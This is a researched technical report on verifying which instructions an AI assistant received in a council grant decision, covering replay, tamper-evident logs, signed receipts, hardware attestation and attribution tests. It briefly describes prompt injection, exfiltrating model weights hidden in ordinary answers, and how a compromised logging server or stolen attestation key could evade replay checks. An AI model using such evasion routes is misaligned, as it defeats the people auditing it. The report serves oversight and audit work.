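A full replay requires the weights, the exact input, the sampling settings and, for the strictest check, the seed. An organisation that runs an open model can keep all of these. If the council did so, an outside expert could use the records and the name of the model to repeat the test independently. The council should save the token sequences as well as the text, because the same sentence can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

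A customer of a closed model cannot replay a decision alone. The provider could run the replay, but the investigator would have to trust its report, and the provider might have an interest in the result. The provider also needs to have kept the old model and settings. Three months after a decision, it may have replaced both. If the customer saved the token probabilities that came with the answer, the investigator could compare them token by token with those from the replay, which is more informative than checking whether the words match.

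A replay can't show that the log is authentic, because someone who can replace both the prompt and the answer could leave a pair that replays perfectly. The log therefore needs its own protection against tampering. Even with an unaltered log, a successful replay shows only that the logged prompt can account for the answer. Testing whether a particular instruction made the difference requires rerunning the model with that instruction removed.

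### When a replay fails

A failed replay means that something differed between the original run and the check, but does not show whether it was the prompt, the model or the settings. In November 2025, for example, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B and compared the answers with those from their own copy of the model. Three companies' answers diverged noticeably. The researchers found by manual inspection that two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older chat template with an older system prompt.

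The researchers think this explains much of the divergence, but they did not separate it from other possible causes. The scores alone could not have identified the prompt as the cause, since heavy compression of the model can also raise them. Legitimate differences in software can look suspicious too. One widely used program for running models, with the correct weights and settings, produced differences about as large as those from a form of compression the researchers were trying to detect.

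An investigator can narrow down the cause by replaying undisputed decisions from the same day. Suppose replaying with the stored wording of version 14 reproduces the council's decisions from 08:40 and 17:10, but not those from 11:20 and 16:45. The cause is probably something that changed during the day and changed back, such as the prompt, the savings limit in the settings table, or a gateway that sent requests to another model for a few hours. A lasting difference in hardware or software is unlikely, because it should have affected all four decisions.

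The investigator then tests these possibilities one at a time, keeping everything else the same. If using the draft from the email brings the scores for both failed decisions back to normal, and no other change does, that is strong evidence that the assistant was running on the draft or something very close to it. If nothing the investigator tries brings the scores back to normal, the replay has still shown that something that affected the decisions is missing from the log or recorded incorrectly.

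## Signed and tamper-evident records

A replay relies on the log being accurate. If the person who edited version 14 restored the old wording at 17:00, then opened the log that evening and replaced b207… with 5e1c… beside every decision made since 09:00, an investigator who compared the log with the stored prompt would find that they matched and see no sign of an edit. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable but does not prevent them.

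### From one hash to an outside witness

The council could build a tamper-evident log in four steps. It would start by hashing each complete record, including the time, claim reference, prompt hash, model name and answer. The application would store this hash beside the record. The hash would expose a disk fault, or an edit by someone who forgets to update it, but a careful forger could recompute it.

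Next, the application chains the hashes together. Each link combines the previous link with the hash of the new record:

linkₙ = SHA-256(linkₙ₋₁ followed by the hash of record n)

Altering the record from 11:20 now changes its link and every later one. The forger can still recompute the rest of the chain, which takes an ordinary computer seconds even for a million records. But the latest link depends on the whole history, so the council can protect every earlier record by protecting that link's 32 bytes.

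The council then digitally signs the latest link with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger who can write to the database but does not have the private key cannot sign a rewritten chain. However, they could still delete the last few hours of records and present an older signed link as the latest.

Finally, the council sends the signed link every hour to someone outside its control, such as its external auditor. A link is 32 bytes and a signature of the common Ed25519 type is 64, so a year of hourly copies takes up less than a megabyte. The evening forgery now fails even if the forger has the private key, because the rewritten chain does not match the auditor's copies. The 09:00 link still matches but the 10:00 link does not, so the first altered record dates from the hour between them. The links do not contain the original records, so the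 council also needs a backup that the forger cannot reach.

| Step | What it exposes | What a forger can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash each record | Accidental damage and careless edits | Edit a record and recompute its hash |
| Chain the hashes | A change to one record that leaves the later links as they were | Recompute all the later links, or cut off the end of the chain |
| Sign the latest link | A rewritten chain from someone without the key | Use a stolen key, or present an old signed link as the latest |
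| Deposit the link outside | Any change to records from before the deposit | Alter recent records before the next deposit |

Someone who steals the signing key can also add false new records under the council's name. In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) review earlier work on limiting the damage, including a secure audit log by Schneier and Kelsey that combines hash chains with changing keys. In such a scheme, the software derives a new key from the old one with a one-way function, then erases the old one. A thief who takes today's key cannot compute yesterday's, so they cannot alter yesterday's entries without detection. Bellare and Yee formally defined this property and called it forward integrity. It does not protect entries written after the theft.

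None of these steps makes a record true. If the log entry contains only the label "version 14", a hash chain preserves the label but doesn't make it more informative.

### Proofs about a single record

A claimant's lawyer may want to confirm that one record was in the log when the auditor received a deposit. With a simple chain, the lawyer needs the hash of every record between the disputed one and the deposit, which comes to 32 MB for a million records.

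A Merkle tree makes this check much smaller. The software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The council signs and deposits this last hash, called the root, in place of the latest link.

Take a log of eight records with hashes h₁ to h₈. To prove that record 3 is included, the council supplies three hashes: h₄, the hash covering records 1 and 2, and the hash covering records 5 to 8. The lawyer then:

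1. hashes record 3 to get h₃;
2. combines h₃ with h₄ to get the hash for records 3 and 4;
3. combines that with the hash for records 1 and 2;
4. combines the result with the hash for records 5 to 8, and compares it with the deposited root.

If the two roots match, record 3 was in the log in exactly this form. The three supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof, and they let the lawyer check the record without seeing any other claimant's. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million records (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

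A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. Suppose the auditor holds the root from when the log had four records, and the log now has eight. The council supplies the hash covering records 5 to 8, and the auditor combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four records have not changed. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but for a million records the proof is still well under a kilobyte.

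Certificate Transparency uses both kinds of proof on a large scale. Browsers rely on certificates to check that they have reached a genuine website, so a certificate issued to the wrong person could let an impostor pose as a bank. According to Xing and colleagues, the system requires certificates to appear in public append-only logs, where outsiders can check that a certificate is present and that nobody has rewritten the log. The council could publish the roots, though not the claims themselves.

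### Missing entries and conflicting histories

An inclusion proof can show that a record is in the log, but if the software never writes a record, the log has no gap to reveal the omission. The council needs to compare the log with something else, such as the letters it has sent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if 1% of items are bad, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. An auditor could therefore choose 460 letters at random and ask for the record behind each. The sample has to come from the letters, because a sample from the log could never include a missing record.

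The council could also print a signed hash of the record on each letter. If the record later disappeared or changed, the claimant would have evidence that the council had committed to the original version.

A dishonest operator might also keep two logs and show them to different people. The auditor would see a tree in which the decision at 11:20 used prompt 5e1c…, while the claimant's lawyer would see one in which it used b207…. Both roots would have valid signatures, and every proof would be valid within its own tree. The auditor and the lawyer would discover the deception only if they compared roots. Two different signed roots for a log of the same length are strong evidence against the operator, who cannot easily blame a fault in someone else's copy. Publishing each root in one place that everyone consults makes the comparison automatic.

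### Conversations with branches and deletions

A simple chain suits a log that only grows, but people using a chatbot can edit an earlier question, ask for a new answer or delete a conversation. Suppose a caseworker gets a refusal, presses "regenerate", gets a referral and files only the second answer. A record of the final conversation would omit the refusal.

Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), a design by Xing and colleagues, keeps both the original answer and the regenerated one. Each record contains a question, its answer, and the hash of the previous record, so a regenerated answer starts a new branch. A Merkle tree combines the ends of all the branches in a conversation, and another combines all the conversations in a user's account. The user and the server both sign the root of the account's tree. The user's devices exchange their signed roots, which exposes a server that shows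 them different histories.

Xing and colleagues measured a prototype written in Python on one computer, repeating each test 50 times:

| Test | Ordinary update | Merging changes from several devices |
|---|---|---|
| Almost empty account, very short texts | About 0.3 ms | About 0.3 ms |
| 100 conversations, very short texts | About 7 ms | About 18.5 ms |
| 20 conversations, about 21 KB per exchange | About 9 ms | About 58 ms |

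These times exclude the network, disk storage and running the model, but they are short enough that speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In the test with realistic texts, the hashes and signatures increased the size of 2.3 MB of conversation by about 21 KB, or 0.9%. The proof for the last of 100 conversations in the tree took only 256 bytes because its path to the root is short. Most of the others would need seven hashes, or 448 bytes in the prototype's text format.

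The design's records contain the user's question, the answer, the model's settings, information about any uploaded files and the time. They have no field for the system prompt, which is a large gap for an investigation into the model's instructions. A developer could add the prompt's hash to the settings, but the user cannot see what the model read, so the user's signature would confirm only that the server had declared that hash.

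The two signatures are most useful when the signers have opposing interests. A claimant and the council, for example, are unlikely to agree on a false history. But if the "user" is a caseworker or another council program, one organisation may control both keys. Xing and colleagues exclude collusion from their security analysis. Their threat model allows both the user and the server to break the rules, but they call the participants "honest-but-curious" when discussing limitations, so it is not entirely clear how strong an attacker their proofs cover.

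### What it costs to keep the prompts

The council needs to keep the prompt texts as well as their hashes. Suppose it makes 10 million decisions with a 12 KB prompt. Storing the full prompt with every decision would take 120 GB. Storing a 32-byte hash with each decision would take 320 MB, plus one copy of each distinct prompt. Even 500 versions of the prompt would add only 6 MB.

This reduction in storage disappears if the prompt includes each claimant's name and savings, because every resolved prompt is then different and storing them all again takes 120 GB. The council can avoid this by storing the template once and, for each decision, storing the variables, a hash of the template and a hash of the resolved prompt. If the variables take 200 bytes per decision, the total for 10 million decisions is about 2.6 GB.

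To check a decision, the investigator fills in the template with the stored variables and hashes the result. If the hash matches the logged one, the rebuilt text is the text the application recorded. The investigator also needs the code that filled in the template that day, the state of any feature flags, and the text of any documents the application inserted. The council should therefore rebuild a few prompts every day, while it can still find out why a rebuild fails.

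Storage is cheap, so 120 GB may not worry the council. The more important reason to separate the variables is to keep personal data in one place, where the council can control access to it and delete it.

### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

Data protection law can require an organisation to delete someone's personal data, but deleting a record from a hash chain breaks every later link. The council can mostly avoid this conflict by keeping personal data out of the chain. The permanent record would contain the time, the hash of the template and a hash of the personal part, while the name, the savings and the letter would stay in an ordinary database. The council could then delete the database entry without breaking the chain.

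With an ordinary hash of the personal part, someone who knows the claimant's name and the template could find the claimant's savings by hashing guesses until one matches, even after the council has deleted the data. The application should therefore add a salt, a long random value that it stores with the personal data and includes in the hash. Once the council has deleted both the data and the salt, nobody can test a guess. Storing a 16-byte salt for each of 10 million decisions takes another 160 MB.

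Old backups may still contain the deleted data. The council can encrypt each claimant's data with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to erase the data, which makes every copy unreadable. This works only if the keys are kept out of the long-term backups.

In Xing and colleagues' scheme, deleting a conversation replaces its root with a new hash of a deletion label, the old root and the time. The server can remove the text, but the account still shows that a conversation existed and when it was deleted. Both the user and the server must sign the new account root, so the server cannot make its own deletion look like one the user agreed to. The council's log should likewise record who ordered each erasure and why, because otherwise an erasure request would be an easy way to destroy evidence.

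After an erasure, an investigator can still read the template and prove that it applied to the decision, but can no longer rebuild the resolved prompt. Whether the remaining salted hash counts as personal data is a legal question, and legal retention periods may affect when the council can delete anything.

### Checking text before the model reads it

An organisation can also use hashes to check text before the model processes it. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security framework for AI agents that includes "authenticated prompts". The software computes a hash from an input's content, origin and other details, then puts the hash in tags around the input. It can reject an input whose hash is wrong and save the full request for investigation.

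The framework mainly targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. In the examples, tags with hashes surround user messages and tool results, but the system message has no hash. Editing version 14 would therefore not trigger this check. Neelou and colleagues mention that engineers could set up an alert for changes to the system prompt, but they do not develop the idea. They also give no formula for the hash. If the hash did not depend on a secret key, an attacker could compute a valid one for a malicious input.

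The paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how well the framework works in practice. The framework adds its own security rules and policies to the text the model reads. An operator who adopted it would have to log those additions, or the resolved prompt would be incomplete.

Rinberg and colleagues outline a stricter check, designed to detect an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary answers. In their system, a server at the boundary logs every input, output and random seed, and a separate server replays a random sample. They assume that the log is correct, but explain that an attacker could send some answers without logging them, or log the answer the model should have given while sending a different one. The replay would then find nothing wrong, even if the server running it was not compromised.

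Rinberg and colleagues suggest two ledgers to protect records after the software has written them. The "inference ledger" is a Merkle tree with one entry for each request and answer, and the other is a similar ledger for versions of the model. The main server would hash whatever it loads and check that the hash is in the ledger. A trusted logging device would hold the signing key. Other systems would store the hashes they had seen and check from time to time that these were still in the ledgers, so a forger would have to break into many systems at once. The proposal is a short part of an appendix, and the researchers did not build or test it.

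The council could extend the idea with a ledger of approved prompts. The application would hash the stored template before every request and stop if the hash was not in the ledger. The edit to version 14 would have stopped the assistant at 09:00, unless the editor had also registered the new text, leaving a dated entry. The check would not block the clerk's change to the savings limit unless the ledger also covered the settings table. Anyone who could change the application could also remove the check, and the manifests in DIB-Bench have the same weakness.

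### Signed receipts from gateways and providers

Everything so far protects records that the council makes on its own systems. The gateway's operator or the provider can still change the text, and only they can say what they did to it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that they record this in a signed statement, which is added to the hosted model's answer and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged.

The statement contains a request commitment, which is a hash of the request as the customer sent it. The customer hashes its own copy in the same way and compares the two hashes. Software can write the same request with different spacing or field order, so AEX converts the request to a standard form before hashing it. The statement also contains a hash of the answer. If the answer arrives in pieces, AEX chains their hashes, starting from the request commitment, so the customer can detect a missing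 or rearranged piece.

Some gateways have good reasons to change a request. AEX therefore allows an effective-request commitment, a hash of the request after the declared changes. Each intermediary that changes the text signs a receipt with the hash before its change and the hash after it. For the council's assistant, the sequence might be:

1. The council sends a request with the hash 3a91….
2. A gateway removes the claimant's name and signs a receipt from 3a91… to c04e….
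3. A second gateway adds a safety notice and signs a receipt from c04e… to 77d2….
4. The provider signs a statement that links 3a91…, 77d2… and the hash of the answer.

The check fails if the receipts do not join up. Otherwise, the investigator knows which companies changed the request, but cannot tell from the hashes what they changed. The investigator can ask the second gateway for its version of the text and check that it hashes to 77d2…, so the gateway cannot substitute a more innocent-looking version.

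The customer chooses whether the AEX hashes cover the whole request, all but certain fields, or only certain fields. In the last case, AEX also records which of the listed fields were absent, so a gateway that filled in a missing instructions field would cause a mismatch. If the customer left the instructions out of the hash, the statement would still be valid but would not help show which instructions the AI system used. The customer can also require a statement, in which case a service that supports AEX should return an error if it cannot provide one.

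An outsider could guess a short or predictable request and check the guess against the hash, as with unsalted personal data. Guan recommends including a nonce, a random value that the customer picks for each request. This makes repeated requests harder to link, but the paper's sample statement includes the nonce in readable form, so anyone with the full statement could still test guesses. The customer should therefore keep the statement private.

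Guan tested a prototype with two intermediaries and a simulated provider on one machine. All 100 measured runs passed the checks, and checking typically took about 0.5 milliseconds for a simple request and just under one millisecond with two receipts. The tests show that software can follow the protocol with little delay, but they didn't cover a real provider or traffic across the internet.

Guan states that AEX does not prove the absence of hidden prompts, hidden document retrieval or hidden policy systems. The effective-request commitment is optional and covers only what the provider declares. A provider could sign 77d2… and then put another paragraph in front of the text before the model reads it, and every hash and signature would still be valid. AEX also does not prove which model weights produced the answer.

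A signed statement is still better evidence than an unsigned log entry. If other evidence later showed that the provider had added undeclared instructions, the provider could not deny having signed a statement that left them out. However, the signature does not help anyone find those instructions. Guan suggests combining AEX with secure hardware that reports which software is running, so that the customer relies less on the provider's word.

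## Secure hardware that reports what was run

A provider's signature on a statement, as in AEX, identifies who made the statement but gives no evidence of what software the provider ran. Some processors can supply that evidence with an attestation, which here means a signed report that identifies a program. The processor runs the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine's software cannot read or alter.

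### From launch to signed report

The process has four steps, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*:

1. The processor isolates the program's memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system.
2. At launch, the platform computes a hash of the exact program image. This hash is the measurement.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The program can add some bytes of its own to the report.
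4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

The extra bytes often contain a nonce from the verifier, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. They can also contain a public key that the program generated inside the TEE. The verifier can use this key to confirm that its encrypted connection ends inside the TEE and not in another program on the same machine.

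A matching measurement shows which program is running. Xie and colleagues point out that it shows the code is trustworthy only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild it and get the same measurement.

### Prompts loaded after launch

Suppose the council runs an open model in a TEE, and its program fetches version 14 from the prompt store for every request. The measurement covers the code that fetches the text, but not the text itself. The edit at 09:00 would not change the measurement, so reports from 08:40 and 11:20 would both pass the check.

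*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows users that a developer's AI agent ran behind a particular guardrail, a program that screens the agent's answers. The TEE measures the guardrail and the code around it, then loads the agent. The measurement deliberately leaves out the agent's system prompt, which the developer may want to keep secret, so a developer could change the prompt and still pass the check. In tests on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the check detected all 210 attempts to alter the guardrail, the report or the response.

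Data loaded after the measurement can do more damage than a changed prompt. The security company Trail of Bits audited Private Processing, the TEE service behind some of WhatsApp's AI features. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), its report on the audit, states that the service loaded configuration files after the measurement. According to CyberInsider, an attacker could have used settings in these files to run malicious code inside the TEE while the attestation remained valid.

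### Adding the prompt to the report

The program can cover a prompt that it loads late by hashing it. Once the program has assembled the resolved prompt and the model has answered, it computes

d = SHA-256(nonce, hash of the resolved prompt, hash of the answer)

and places d in the report's extra bytes. Jin and colleagues do something similar with the user's input and the response. Each report took them about 98 milliseconds, so a busy service may prefer to request one report at launch. The program generates a signing key inside the TEE, includes the public half in that report, and signs every later record with the private half.

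With either method, the hash is only as reliable as the program that computes it. An altered program could hash the approved prompt and give the model a different one, but its measurement would change. A verifier with the source code can confirm that the measured program hashes the same text it passes to the model.

In the council's case, the record of the 11:20 refusal would contain the hash of a prompt with the instruction to refuse. Someone who altered the log that evening could not sign a replacement record. The TEE would not have prevented the edit to the prompt, because it attests approved and unauthorised prompts alike. The investigator would still need the stored prompt text and a list of approved prompts.

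### What has to be inside the TEE

The program that computes the hash also has to control what happens to the text afterwards. Each of these tasks leaves a gap if other software performs it outside the TEE:

| Task | Gap if it happens outside |
|---|---|
| Filling in the template | The hash may show what the model read, but not that the text came from the approved template and savings limit |
| Applying the chat template | Software can add instructions after the program computes the hash |
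| Running the model | The report shows what the program sent, but not what the model read |
| Creating and signing the log entry | Software can pair the prompt's hash with a different answer |

The safest place to compute the hash is on the tokens, immediately before the model runs. The hash then covers any instructions added through the chat template, which the manifests in DIB-Bench missed.

The council can store the signed entries outside the TEE, since the signatures would expose any changes. The machine's operator could still delete entries, or restart the program from an older saved state, a risk that Xie and colleagues call rollback. The council would therefore still need the hourly deposits with the auditor.

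In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a design for public agencies that does most of this work inside the secure hardware. The launch measurement covers the model, the scoring rubric and the prompt template. The program then joins the system prompt, the rubric and the application, hashes the whole input, runs the model, and signs the hashes of the input and output. An outside authority supplies a timestamp, which prevents anyone from rerunning an application later and backdating the record.

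The proposal covers the instructions twice, as a template and as part of the full input, but Bicakci reports no implementation. The software that strips hidden text from applications runs outside the TEE, so an auditor has to check that step from separate logs. The prompt and rubric also stay secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. Only an auditor with access to both could recompute the hash of the full input.

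Xie and colleagues' system, AEGIS, puts only a gateway in a TEE. The gateway passes requests and answers on unaltered and adds about six milliseconds per request. Its trusted path is 851 lines of code, short enough for a realistic audit. When the researchers planted ten faults in the code, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. AEGIS could show that a gateway had not changed the council's instructions, but it relies on the provider being honest and does not cover anything the provider adds. Jin and colleagues' system has a similar gap because it calls GPT-5.1 through an outside API.

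### Systems in use and in tests

Most large models run on GPUs, which need their own protection. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how this works on Nvidia's H100. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration as it starts, and signs a report of the results. The program on the main processor compares this report with reference values from Nvidia, and shuts down if they differ. The report does not include the system prompt, which reaches the GPU later as data over an encrypted channel, so evidence about the prompt has to come from the program on the main processor.

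*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes this combination of processor and GPU to catch providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. The researchers had found that tests on outputs worked poorly. Text classifiers, for example, did no better than guessing, with about half their answers right, when deciding whether a response came from the original model or a compressed copy.

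In their design, the launch measurement covers the core of the operating system and a small program that checks the rest of the disk. The inference software, which must be open source, then checks the hash of the model's weights. The researchers compared the speed of Llama 3 8B on one H100 with and without the TEE:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
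| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

Cai and colleagues consider the last row the most important for providers, who serve many customers at once and charge by the token. The figures cover one small model on one GPU, so they may not hold for models that need several GPUs. Delays and prices also depend on the type of TEE. Jin and colleagues measured delays of 25% to 38%, and their Amazon machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as the ordinary one they compared it with.

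The design by Cai and colleagues helps support the delivery claim, even though it does not attest the system prompt separately. A customer who sends a prompt over a connection that ends inside the TEE can read the inference software's source code to see whether it adds anything to the prompt. The provider should also hash the tokenizer's files, which usually include the chat template.

Apple uses attestation for Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests that a phone or laptop cannot handle alone. According to Apple, the attestation includes all the code on the server, and a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a publicly logged software release can read it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that staff cannot widen their access by loading more software onto a running server. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says that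 researchers can download the releases and run them on a Mac.

These assurances cover code. They would also cover a system prompt included in the logged release, but not necessarily one that arrives with the request or in a setting Apple changes later. Apple's security guide has an appendix on services whose configuration can change at runtime, so code attestation alone does not establish that the prompt is covered.

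Meta's Private Processing, which summarises unread messages and suggests wording, does attest its system prompts. They are not part of the launch measurement, so Meta adds them in stages:

1. Meta submits the hash of each new prompt to a log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs and timestamps it.
2. The TEE loads the prompt only after checking it against Cloudflare's signature.
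3. When a phone connects, software in the TEE gathers the signed proofs for everything it has loaded, including the prompts. An AMD processor signs a report that contains a hash of this collection.
4. The phone checks the report and the proofs before sending any messages.

An edit like the one to version 14 would fail at the second step unless someone logged the new text first, which would leave a dated entry. But Meta keeps the prompts private, so outsiders can learn that it has logged a new one and still cannot read it. They also have to rely on Cloudflare to preserve old entries, because Meta describes the log as a simple list, not a Merkle tree. The proofs cover the prompts the TEE has loaded, not the resolved prompt for each request. Meta's servers also do not store requests, so someone investigating a particular summary would depend largely on what the phone had saved.

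Other systems may also cover the prompt. Bicakci writes that Microsoft's Azure confidential inferencing service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt. This second-hand description doesn't explain how the service checks the prompt. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests individual operations, including chat sessions, on Intel processors and Nvidia H100s. The party requesting the attestation specifies the model, configuration and query, so the system prompt could be among the attested inputs.

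### Attacks on attestation

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and places a device between the processor and the memory to record the data passing between them (SecurityWeek). The device costs under $1,000 to build (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers used the device to extract secret keys, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines that still had trusted status. They also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection, so that AI workloads could run outside any TEE.

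Theft of an attestation key is one of the most serious attacks on a prompt log, because the thief can sign a report with any measurement and any prompt hash, and an ordinary check would accept it.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel plans none either, according to SC Media. That position is reasonable for customers who mainly fear remote hackers, but less reassuring in a dispute over a prompt log, where the organisation under investigation may own the machine.

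A forger might not need the operator's machine. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) reports that the service's attestation was not tied to Meta's machines, so an attacker could have impersonated the service with a compromised AMD processor from anywhere, as heise online's *Writing Help* explains. Meta's white paper now includes authorised host identities among the logged items, so a verifier can reject unknown processors. This check does not help if someone has extracted the key from a processor on the list.

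Other attacks exploit software, which manufacturers and operators can usually repair. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found a flaw in February 2025 in how AMD processors checked updates to their microcode, the low-level code inside the chip. The flaw allowed malicious microcode to load on machines running AMD's TEE. Attestation reports include version numbers for such components, so a verifier can reject machines that lack a fix. WhatsApp, for example, has built-in minimum versions.

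Trail of Bits found 28 issues in Meta's service, eight of them of high severity. A separate audit for Meta by the security company NCC Group, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), found 21. One would have let an attacker keep using an old software image with known flaws indefinitely. Meta had fixed 16 of the 21 by the end of that audit. According to heise online, it fixed most of the critical flaws from both audits before launch. Since such a well-funded project had this many serious flaws, a smaller organisation would probably also need an outside audit before relying on its own attestations.

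### Whom an investigator still has to trust

Attestation is most useful for the accuracy and delivery claims. If the measured program assembles the prompt, runs the model and writes the record, the attested hash is strong evidence of what the model received. Attestation only partly supports the integrity claim, because signatures expose altered records but not necessarily deleted ones. It provides no evidence that a particular instruction influenced the answer.

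Relying on the hardware's report means trusting the processor's manufacturer and everyone with physical access to the machine. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Bicakci thinks such proofs still require too much computation for large models.

The investigator also has to trust whoever decides which measurement is correct. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if an agency maintains its own list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to hold it. Outsiders can check a measurement only if they can rebuild the software, and Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not rebuild WhatsApp's images. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that WhatsApp users must trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the parts that are not open source, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or with Fastly, the company that relays the traffic.

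A team leader at the council with only a password for the prompt store could change version 14 but could not forge an attested record of the model's input. A technician with access to the server room might be able to forge one, so an investigator should ask who operates the hardware before relying on its reports.

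## Whether a recorded instruction influenced the decision

Even an attested record of the model's input does not show whether an instruction influenced the decision. The model may have disregarded the instruction and acted on something else, such as its training, a retrieved document or a message from another AI agent. To find out whether a particular line of the prompt mattered, an investigator has to test its effect.

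### Running the decision with and without the instruction

Suppose a man applies to the council for the heating grant with a page missing from his bank statement, and the assistant refuses his claim. The prompt contains the line "treat incomplete evidence as a reason to refuse", and reliable records show that the model received it. The investigator runs the same claim 100 times with the full prompt and 100 times without that line, keeping the model, the settings and any retrieved documents the same. The assistant refuses 82 times with the line and 31 times without it.

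The difference is 51 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) ≈ 0.060.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, is about 39 to 63 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. If the refusal rates are near 50%, narrowing the margin of error to 5 points takes about 770 runs of each version.

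This counterfactual test examines the effect of one part of a known prompt, while the likelihood comparison in a replay helps identify which prompt the model read. The 31 refusals without the line also show that something else can lead to a refusal, perhaps another instruction, a guidance document or the model's training. The investigator can test the first two by removing them one at a time.

For the edit to version 14, the investigator should compare the refusal wording with the approved wording rather than simply delete the line, because the council never meant to run the assistant without a rule on savings. It also helps to delete an unrelated line of similar length as a control, since even a typing error can shift a model's answers. If that deletion also cuts refusals from 82 to about 50, much of the apparent effect may have little to do with the instruction's content.

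### Why the average does not settle one case

The 51 points are an average effect under the conditions of the rerun. The man wants to know about one letter, and the assistant would sometimes have refused him even without the instruction.

Each run that includes the line can be paired with an otherwise identical run that lacks it. The refusal rates, 82% with the line and 31% without it, add up to 113%, so at least 13 in every 100 pairs must contain two refusals. At most 31 can, because there are only 31 refusals without the line. Of the 82 refusals with the line, between 51 and 69 would therefore have had a different outcome without it. The probability that the line changed the outcome for the man's letter is thus between 62% and 84%, before allowing for sampling error.

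A logged random seed can help show whether an instruction influenced the decision, because the investigator can remove the instruction and rerun the system with the same random values. But once the new answer differs from the original by a single word, the remaining random values apply to different choices, so the rerun does not prove what the system would have decided without the instruction.

Instructions can also interact. Suppose the prompt has a second line telling the assistant to refuse claims with missing pages:

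| Incomplete-evidence line | Missing-page line | Refusals in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 82 |
| Removed | Present | 80 |
| Present | Removed | 81 |
| Removed | Removed | 31 |

If either of two lines in a system prompt is enough to produce a decision, removing only one has almost no effect. An investigator who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither influenced the decision. Two lines can also have an effect only in combination.

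### Estimating the effect of every part of the prompt

A prompt with 20 instructions has about a million combinations of lines to keep or remove. Context attribution methods estimate the effect of each part from a small number of them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced an influential version:

1. Split the text into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection and compute the probability p that the model would still give the original answer.
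3. Repeat with other random selections. In one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.
4. Convert each p to log(p / (1 − p)), and fit a linear model that predicts this value from the sentences that remain. The fitting method sets most of the weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.
5. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the method can find a single dominant instruction. But these instructions were in outside material such as web articles, and a line in a system prompt may have a weaker effect.

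A linear model divides the combined effect of overlapping instructions between them. Fitted directly to the refusal rates in the table above, it would attribute 26 percentage points to the incomplete-evidence line and 25 to the missing-page line. These estimates are more useful than two effects near zero, but neither predicts what would happen if the council deleted one line.

Later methods include two from 2025: TracLLM, which searches long texts for influential passages, and TokenShapley, which scores individual tokens. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared them with ContextCite and another method, AttriBoT, on three open models. They measured how well each method's scores ranked the effects of removing different parts of the text, with 1 as a perfect score. On the three main datasets, ContextCite scored between 0.77 and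 0.97 and TokenShapley between 0.11 and 0.56. Trinh and colleagues note that this measure favours methods that work by removing text, as ContextCite does.

They also trained the models on some documents, then asked them questions along with six passages, three from those documents and three from elsewhere. They adapted the four methods to identify which passages contained material the model had already learned. The best score was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

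Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure, since a passage that supports the answer can score low just because the model already knew the material. For the council, a low score could still correctly answer the narrower question of whether the instruction changed the result. The instruction made no difference if the assistant would have refused the man anyway. But the score does not distinguish an irrelevant instruction from one that duplicates the model's training.

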